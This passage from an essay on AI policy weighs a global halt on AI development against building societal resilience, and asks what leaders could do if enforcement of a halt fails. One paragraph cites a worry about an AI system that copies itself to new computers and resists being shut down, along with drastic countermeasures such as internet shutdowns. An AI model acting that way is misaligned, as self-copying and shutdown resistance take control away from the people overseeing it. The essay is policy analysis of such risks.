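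Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put less weight on controlling AI development. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want society to become better at withstanding harm from them. They call this resilience the most neglected defense. They also expect people and organizations to change more slowly than AI does, which would delay many of its effects even without a halt. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. They accept that slowing AI can buy valuable time, but criticize people who treat it as the main way to stay safe.

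The slowness of organizations is less reassuring when the danger comes from attackers, because a criminal can use a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital may take months to approve a software update. This gap makes resilience more urgent, but it also means that improvements to resilience may come too late.

Resilience would also make a halt easier to enforce. If hospitals fixed security flaws quickly and DNA suppliers screened every order, a model would need to be more capable to cause a catastrophe, so the danger level for misuse would rise. At the middle rate, a tenfold rise would postpone stricter limits by two and a half years. Governments can therefore improve defenses, which doesn't require monitoring anyone's computer, while also enforcing a halt.

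Defenders may be able to do little against some threats. Pilz and colleagues give the example of an AI-designed toxic substance for which even a more capable model might not find a cure. Peter Barnett worries about a dangerous system that can copy itself to new computers and resist being shut down. He cites a RAND report that considered shutting down the internet, or setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere to disable electronics. Even those measures might fail, because some data centers are shielded against such pulses.

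Scher and colleagues mention strengthening defenders as an alternative to their agreement but reject it. They think humanity could probably survive the misuse of AI, even on an unprecedented scale, but might never recover from losing control of a superintelligence. Someone who shares that view should welcome better defenses without expecting them to replace a halt. Someone who worries mainly about hackers and bioweapons could rely much more on defenses and less on a halt.

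### When enforcement can no longer keep up

MIRI doesn't promise that its proposed halt would last as long as necessary. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues believed that their agreement would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it immediately, but that advances in AI capabilities or development methods could make it less effective. The controls might therefore fail before researchers know how to build a superintelligence safely.

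In the eighth year of a halt, inspectors might conclude that a few gaming cards will soon be enough to train a dangerous model, while alignment researchers say they need ten more years. Leaders could start monitoring homes, which would invade people's privacy and might not work. They could keep the old limits and hope that nobody secretly trains a dangerous model. Or they could let the most careful project build a more advanced AI before somebody else does, knowing that its safety methods are unfinished.

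All three options are bad, but leaders who never tried a halt would probably face them earlier and with less safety research. Leaders would be worse off after a halt only if it left a large overhang or dangerous new surveillance powers, or if they had spent the time waiting instead of preparing. MIRI's plan ends with a globally monitored project to build a superintelligence. The halt might fail before that project is safe to start, so governments should agree on who would run it, and under what safeguards, while they can still enforce the limits on everyone else.
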